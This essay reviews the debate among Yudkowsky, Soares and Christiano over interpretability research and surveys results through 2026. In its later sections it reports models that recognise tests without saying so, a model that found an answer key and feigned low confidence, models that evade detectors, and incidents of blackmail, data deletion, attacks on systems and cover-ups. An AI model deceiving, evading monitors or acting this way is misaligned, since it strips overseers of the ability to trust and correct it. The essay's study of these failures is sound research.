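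Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to do something cruder. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they allow that lucky developers might catch an AI thinking about which parts of its plan people are least likely to understand. They also imagine a company whose young AI announces a future betrayal. The company blames alarmist writing in the training data and trains the AI to stop mentioning it. In this scenario, the political problem of point 26 leads to the technical problem of point 27. The failure comes from how the company behaves, so better tools would prevent it only if somebody could make companies act on the results.

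### Too pessimistic, or uninformed?

Christiano most sharply criticized Yudkowsky's confidence, calling him "unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability" and "mostly ignorant about the current state of the field." He thought Yudkowsky underrated both how much people could come to understand and what they could do with that understanding. Christiano agreed that the problem seemed hard and that many people were too optimistic, and said he might have been sympathetic if Yudkowsky had been moderately confident. But as far as Christiano could tell, Yudkowsky's view came mostly from general intuitions, which he found unpersuasive from someone who didn't know the area well.

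The essay partly supports this charge. The only interpretability work Yudkowsky describes in these four points is drawing graphs of attention, and he doesn't discuss the rebuilt curve detectors. He did keep in touch with Olah, though, and had told Cotra that every year or two he asked whether Olah was getting all the money he could use. Christiano said that he mostly stated his disagreements without arguing for them, so his reply shows where he thought Yudkowsky was overconfident more than it proves Yudkowsky wrong.

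### What MIRI wanted to pay for

MIRI supported the research despite its pessimism. In November 2021 Soares wrote for MIRI that Circuits-style work "deserves all possible dollars that can be productively spent on it," and that he and his colleagues had said so for years. In his comments to Cotra, Yudkowsky said he sometimes reminded Open Philanthropy that he wished it were possible to spend a billion dollars on Olah's research. A billion dollars is about 60 times what Open Philanthropy eventually paid out through its 2021 request, across all four research directions.

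Soares made the remark while announcing a different experiment, the Visible Thoughts Project. MIRI wanted to see whether a language model could learn to write down useful thoughts on the way to its answer, without looking inside the model as circuits researchers do. The project used text adventures, in which a player types actions and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. MIRI asked writers to add what the dungeon master was thinking at each step, such as what a character knows or where the plot's tension lies.

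A complete story would have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, most of them thoughts, and would take a skilled writer around two months. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories and $1 million for a further hundred. Yudkowsky, or people he chose, would decide which were good enough. MIRI then planned to train a model in two parts. One would read the story so far and write a thought, and the other would read the story and the thought and write the next passage. If the thoughts mattered, an observer could use them to predict the plot, and editing a thought would change the story in a predictable way. The editing test was important because the second part also read the story, so it could have learned to ignore the thoughts.

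Soares had little hope for alignment plans that depend on AIs having thoughts people can read, but he and Yudkowsky wanted evidence about whether AIs could have such thoughts. They also hoped to find people who could run projects for MIRI. The institute had tried the work privately in mid-2021 and found it too slow. In March 2023 it replaced the $20,000 prizes with payments of $10 a step, which halved the price of a full-length story. It closed the project on 31 May 2024 without giving a reason in its notice. By then the experiment had produced no published answer to the question it was meant to test.

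Soares later gave a reason to worry even if interpretability research succeeds. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he called the research an important foundation for a future science of artificial minds. But he expected a clear view inside a network to reveal a mess, and thought that people would learn how to make the system more capable before they learned how to aim it, so alignment would always lag behind. If he is right, faster interpretability research could leave less time to solve alignment.

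In the same essay, Soares describes what adequate understanding might look like. He imagines several teams that can hand-write small programs to do what only trained networks could do before, and that can predict a network's strange failures in advance. This is close to what Olah and Cammarata did with curves and to what Christiano wanted others to do next, but Soares wants it at the scale of whole minds, with competing theories of how those minds will change as they grow. He warns that even then, a theory that fits every laboratory result may fail the first time an AI actually has the chance to seize power, much as Newton's mechanics fails near the speed of light.

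### His view since 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another part of the book's supplement, that they "are fans of this field." They would still advise a foundation to spend a billion dollars on it, partly because a funder can tell good research from bad more easily in interpretability than in MIRI's own area. They guess that the field is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be.

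That guess is the closest Yudkowsky has come to putting a number on "too late." At the optimistic end, if ten years of work had covered 1/50th of the distance, the rest would take 490 years at the same pace. But progress doesn't have to be steady, and Christiano's hopes depend on people learning to automate the work. The guess also spans a factor of 100, and Yudkowsky doesn't say how to measure what counts as halfway.

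Yudkowsky does describe one result that impressed him, a demonstration from around December 2024 by the research lab Transluce. Language models at the time often answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce had recorded which texts most strongly activated each position in a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and had trained another AI to summarize the results in English. When the model got the question wrong, some of the most active positions were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. The researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, and the model answered correctly.

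Yudkowsky strongly praised the demonstration because he had never seen anyone trace a language model's error to an influence inside it and remove it. It is a small exception to his point that finding a problem doesn't fix it, since here finding the cause led directly to a fix. But everyone knew the right answer beforehand, and the model wasn't hiding anything. He also notes that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program, and that knowing roughly what millions of positions relate to is different from knowing everything that one of them means. His standard is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could say what every number in it stood for. He and Soares think interpretability has reached less than a thousandth of that level, though they say they didn't calculate the figure.

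In 2026, Yudkowsky was still pessimistic about the larger problem of aligning superhuman AI. In a debate that August with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, he said he expected it to be beyond the reach of current human institutions "or their close neighbors" (gustaf 2026, *Transcript*). Irving signaled strong disagreement.

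## Where the three disagree, and what research since 2021 shows

### From small pieces to large models

Christiano hoped that fully explaining small pieces of models would lead to automated explanations of large models, but Yudkowsky doubted that explanations of the pieces would ever combine to explain a whole model.

Automation has gone furthest in naming features. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported that the company's researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial language model, and used another AI to work out what features mean. A person who spent one minute on each would need 57 years of nonstop work, so this is the kind of automation Christiano had in mind. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is at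 most 3% of them.

Researchers had made less progress on circuits. Amodei expected a model to contain millions, but researchers had traced only a small number by hand. In one example, someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin."

Anthropic's researchers find such chains by training a more readable replacement for parts of the model, built from features, and tracing how each feature influences the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues published the method in 2025 as *Circuit Tracing*. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire later tried it on a mechanism that researchers already understood. The method resembles Christiano's replacement test, but its replacement is trained, so a good match doesn't prove that anyone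 understands the algorithm.

Another Goodfire result bears on the earlier doubt about what the curve detectors' weak responses mean. Its researchers removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, a type that sends each word through only a few of its many subnetworks. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If weak activations matter so little, researchers can mostly ignore them when they work out what a neuron does. But the 2.9% is an average, which could hide the faults Olah wanted to find, those that appear only in rare situations. The remaining 8% are also still the network's own activations, so the experiment shows which activations matter but not that anyone can explain them.

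Nick Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, says a retrained InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. In the original, he and his colleagues could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) reports that he retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, but the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of that layer easy to interpret.

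He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one has neurons for many specific cars. This is evidence against Olah's "Valley of Confused Abstractions," at least for image models with a good architecture, and makes Christiano's preference for small models look less risky.

But it falls short of what Olah meant by complete understanding. Recognizing what every neuron responds to is easier than explaining every weight or rebuilding the network by hand. Cammarata presents his essay as an informal working hypothesis, and it relies heavily on his judgment of what counts as interpretable.

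According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano worked in 2021, responded that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton also thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure is half the low end of Yudkowsky and Soares's guess about how far the field has come, although the two don't measure quite the same thing. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right if people can name most neurons but can rarely say how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata says that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. So far, researchers have come much closer to fulfilling Christiano's hope in naming the parts than in explaining how they work together.

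### Whether the contents make sense to people

Yudkowsky expected the contents of a language model to be very alien, while Olah and Christiano had more hope that the first powerful systems would think in ways people recognize.

Early results on language models supported the pessimists. Amodei recalls that he and his colleagues could interpret some neurons immediately, but that the vast majority were "an incoherent pastiche" of unrelated words and concepts. Researchers attributed this to superposition, and from 2023 they tried to separate the concepts with sparse autoencoders.

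A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x′ = Vf + c

Here f is the long list and x′ is an attempt to rebuild x from it. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make this quantity small:

(size of x − x′)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalizes lost information, and the second penalizes having many entries active at once, with the constant λ setting how heavily. If the model represents many concepts with few neurons and uses only a few concepts at a time, the solution with the lowest total penalty should give each concept its own entry. This is close to the "unfolding" that Olah asked about in 2021.

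At first it seemed to work. Amodei mentions features for hedging or hesitating and for genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

By 2025 much of the excitement had faded. *The Story So Far* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that teams mapping the same model got different features, and that many features were vaguer than they had looked. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also fire on merely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. In practical tasks such as detecting lies, the features generally did no better than simpler methods like the linear probe. A researcher builds a probe for cats by averaging a model's activations over many texts about cats, then checks whether later activations point in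 the same direction. But a probe finds only what somebody thought to look for, which is the limitation Olah wanted to escape.

Cammarata now argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Olah found the best-known example, a car feature that InceptionV1 seemed to spread across its dog neurons. Cammarata says that nothing in the network recovers the car feature from that combination, and that he knows of no second published example. According to *Media Monitor*, he also now thinks that the neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape they have in common.

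Cammarata reports something similar in language models. Neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model, can produce positive or negative values, and he and his colleagues counted each side as a "neuron pole." In preliminary audits, they estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function and about 7% have two related ones. They didn't yet understand another 2–4%. Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to detect unrelated things started with one thing and branched out to related ones. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself," which doesn't contain "iy."

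In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons by its most generous measure. The models and methods have changed since then, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. He also warns that the new figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called it interesting but said it didn't significantly change the overall picture.

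If Cammarata is right, an auditor could read many connections without first training a second network to separate the meanings. Christiano would also have been right in 2021 to suspect that he had overestimated how messy neurons would be.

Newer tools translate activations into words, which makes Yudkowsky's prediction easier to test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the contents were alien, ordinary sentences should be a poor way to pass them on. They found that the descriptions became more informative over training in three Claude models, and that they included traits the model had inferred from context, such as a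 user's occupation. But because the training rewards only accurate rebuilding, the two copies could rely on wording that carries information no human reader would notice, so good reconstruction doesn't prove that people understand everything in the activation.

Anthropic's Jacobian lens starts from the words a model might output. Researchers calculate how small changes at an intermediate layer would affect the chance of a given word, and average the results over many examples. When someone asks a model what currency people use in the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the lens shows "France," which appears in neither the question nor the answer. If researchers replace "France" with "China" inside the model, the answer changes to China's currency. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that removes noisy readings and shows such intermediate steps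 more reliably.

These experiments show that some of a model's reasoning passes through concepts people recognize, which is evidence against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's claim. However, the lens can only return words, so it would miss a concept that has no word.

Yudkowsky's own test is a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on predictions. In *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency*, they bet on whether anyone will have found a useful pattern inside a language model that would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Researchers had located where a model called GPT-J stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France, and had edited it to say Rome. Under the market's criteria, this doesn't count, because AI pioneers could have written such a fact into a program by hand. Maps of physical space inside a model wouldn't count either, nor would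 older statistical methods such as linear regression. By the same reasoning, the chain from Dallas to Austin looks too familiar to qualify.

The market is meant to cover whatever lets these models do things that earlier AI couldn't, such as talking like a person. Yudkowsky decides the outcome himself, so traders are betting partly on his judgment. In May 2026 the price implied a 26% chance of a yes. A yes would count against his view, because it would mean that a model contained something new that people could understand. A no would be less informative, because researchers might have failed to understand the unfamiliar parts or found only familiar ones.

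### What the warnings have changed

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much good it would do to catch a model with bad intentions. Some of the evidence comes from flaws that researchers planted. In an exercise that Amodei describes, a red team gave a model a hidden problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several blue teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents their translation tool to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without the model's training data, which outside auditors may not have.

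Auditors have also found things that nobody planted. While working on a task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview accidentally came across the answer key. *The Story So Far* reports that when researchers translated the model's activations into English, the translation included a remark that too much confidence would "look suspicious." The model gave the correct answer but claimed low confidence, a very small deception of the kind Christiano hoped researchers would be able to see.

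Anthropic also used a probe to check whether the model recognized that it was in a test, and found that it did between 8% and 17% of the time. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, translated activations revealed cases where the model classified its situation as a test but didn't say so. These results show that models sometimes detect that they are being watched, as Olah had feared, but they don't show that the models were waiting to misbehave.

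Later results partly support each side. When Anthropic suppressed the activity associated with being tested, Mythos Preview became modestly more likely to cooperate with misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. The company also wrote tests that were harder to recognize as tests, so the warning did lead to better safety work.

Repairing a model directly was harder. Researchers found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active when Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions. When they blocked those features, the model became *more* aggressive, apparently because it also used them in thoughts such as "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it." In an earlier experiment, strengthening a pattern associated with calm made a Claude model less likely to resort to blackmail. Yet in Mythos Preview, patterns associated with positive emotions tended to make misdeeds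 such as deleting important data more likely. Yudkowsky's point that finding a problem doesn't tell you how to fix it holds up fairly well here. In experiments, training models against a detector has made some more honest and led others to evade the detector.

Many warnings still come from watching what models do. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely flattering. As far as the public knows, people noticed the behavior without any warning from circuit analysis, worked out the cause informally, and fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. Potts is optimistic about the long run, but wrote that he still had no success story for interpretability in safety.

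By late 2026, researchers were using interpretability more to explain failures after they happened. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Still, no company seems to have held back a model because of something researchers found inside it. Yudkowsky's political prediction hasn't really been tested, because nobody has yet had to decide whether to stop over a clear internal sign that a model was planning to kill people.

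### A race with the models

Like Yudkowsky, Amodei thought in 2025 that interpretability might not mature in time, but he gave it a real chance. He wanted Anthropic to reach the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years it would work something like an MRI scan for AI, diagnosing problems even in very advanced models.

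By Amodei's own dates, the scan would come three to nine years after the systems that most need it. Five to ten years from 2025 is 2030 to 2035, and he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He hoped that limits on chip exports to China would give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, some of which they could spend on interpretability, but even two years wouldn't close the gap. He didn't think the race was all or nothing, though, because each advance would help people find more problems. Yudkowsky, who thinks people will get only one try, sees much less value in partial progress.

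On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved over the past year toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. For years before that, its main goal had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey explained that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

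That is some way short of Amodei's goal, with at most 13 months left to reach it. The need has also become more urgent, because developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, and newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team therefore wants to inspect activations directly, for much the same reason Olah gave for looking inside networks.

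However, the new tools don't provide everything Olah wanted. A translator can describe a problem nobody anticipated, which a probe can't, but it is itself a network that nobody fully understands. It describes what a model is thinking but not the algorithm that produces those thoughts, so an auditor can't check that algorithm layer by layer.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) described moving from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that directly affect whether AGI goes well. They wanted to choose problems their team was especially well placed to solve and to measure progress by experiment. They believed this approach had already proved more promising, and their main example was Anthropic's work on suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested.

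One commenter under that post objected that people rarely know in advance how an important discovery will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their work would change the world. The commenter thought picking research for its expected impact could steer people away from the deepest results. Potts takes a position between the two. If he had to judge whether a model was safe to release, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioral tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

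Researchers still pursue full reverse engineering. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full time. The people it lists include Olah, as well as David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov, who both received money through Open Philanthropy's request.
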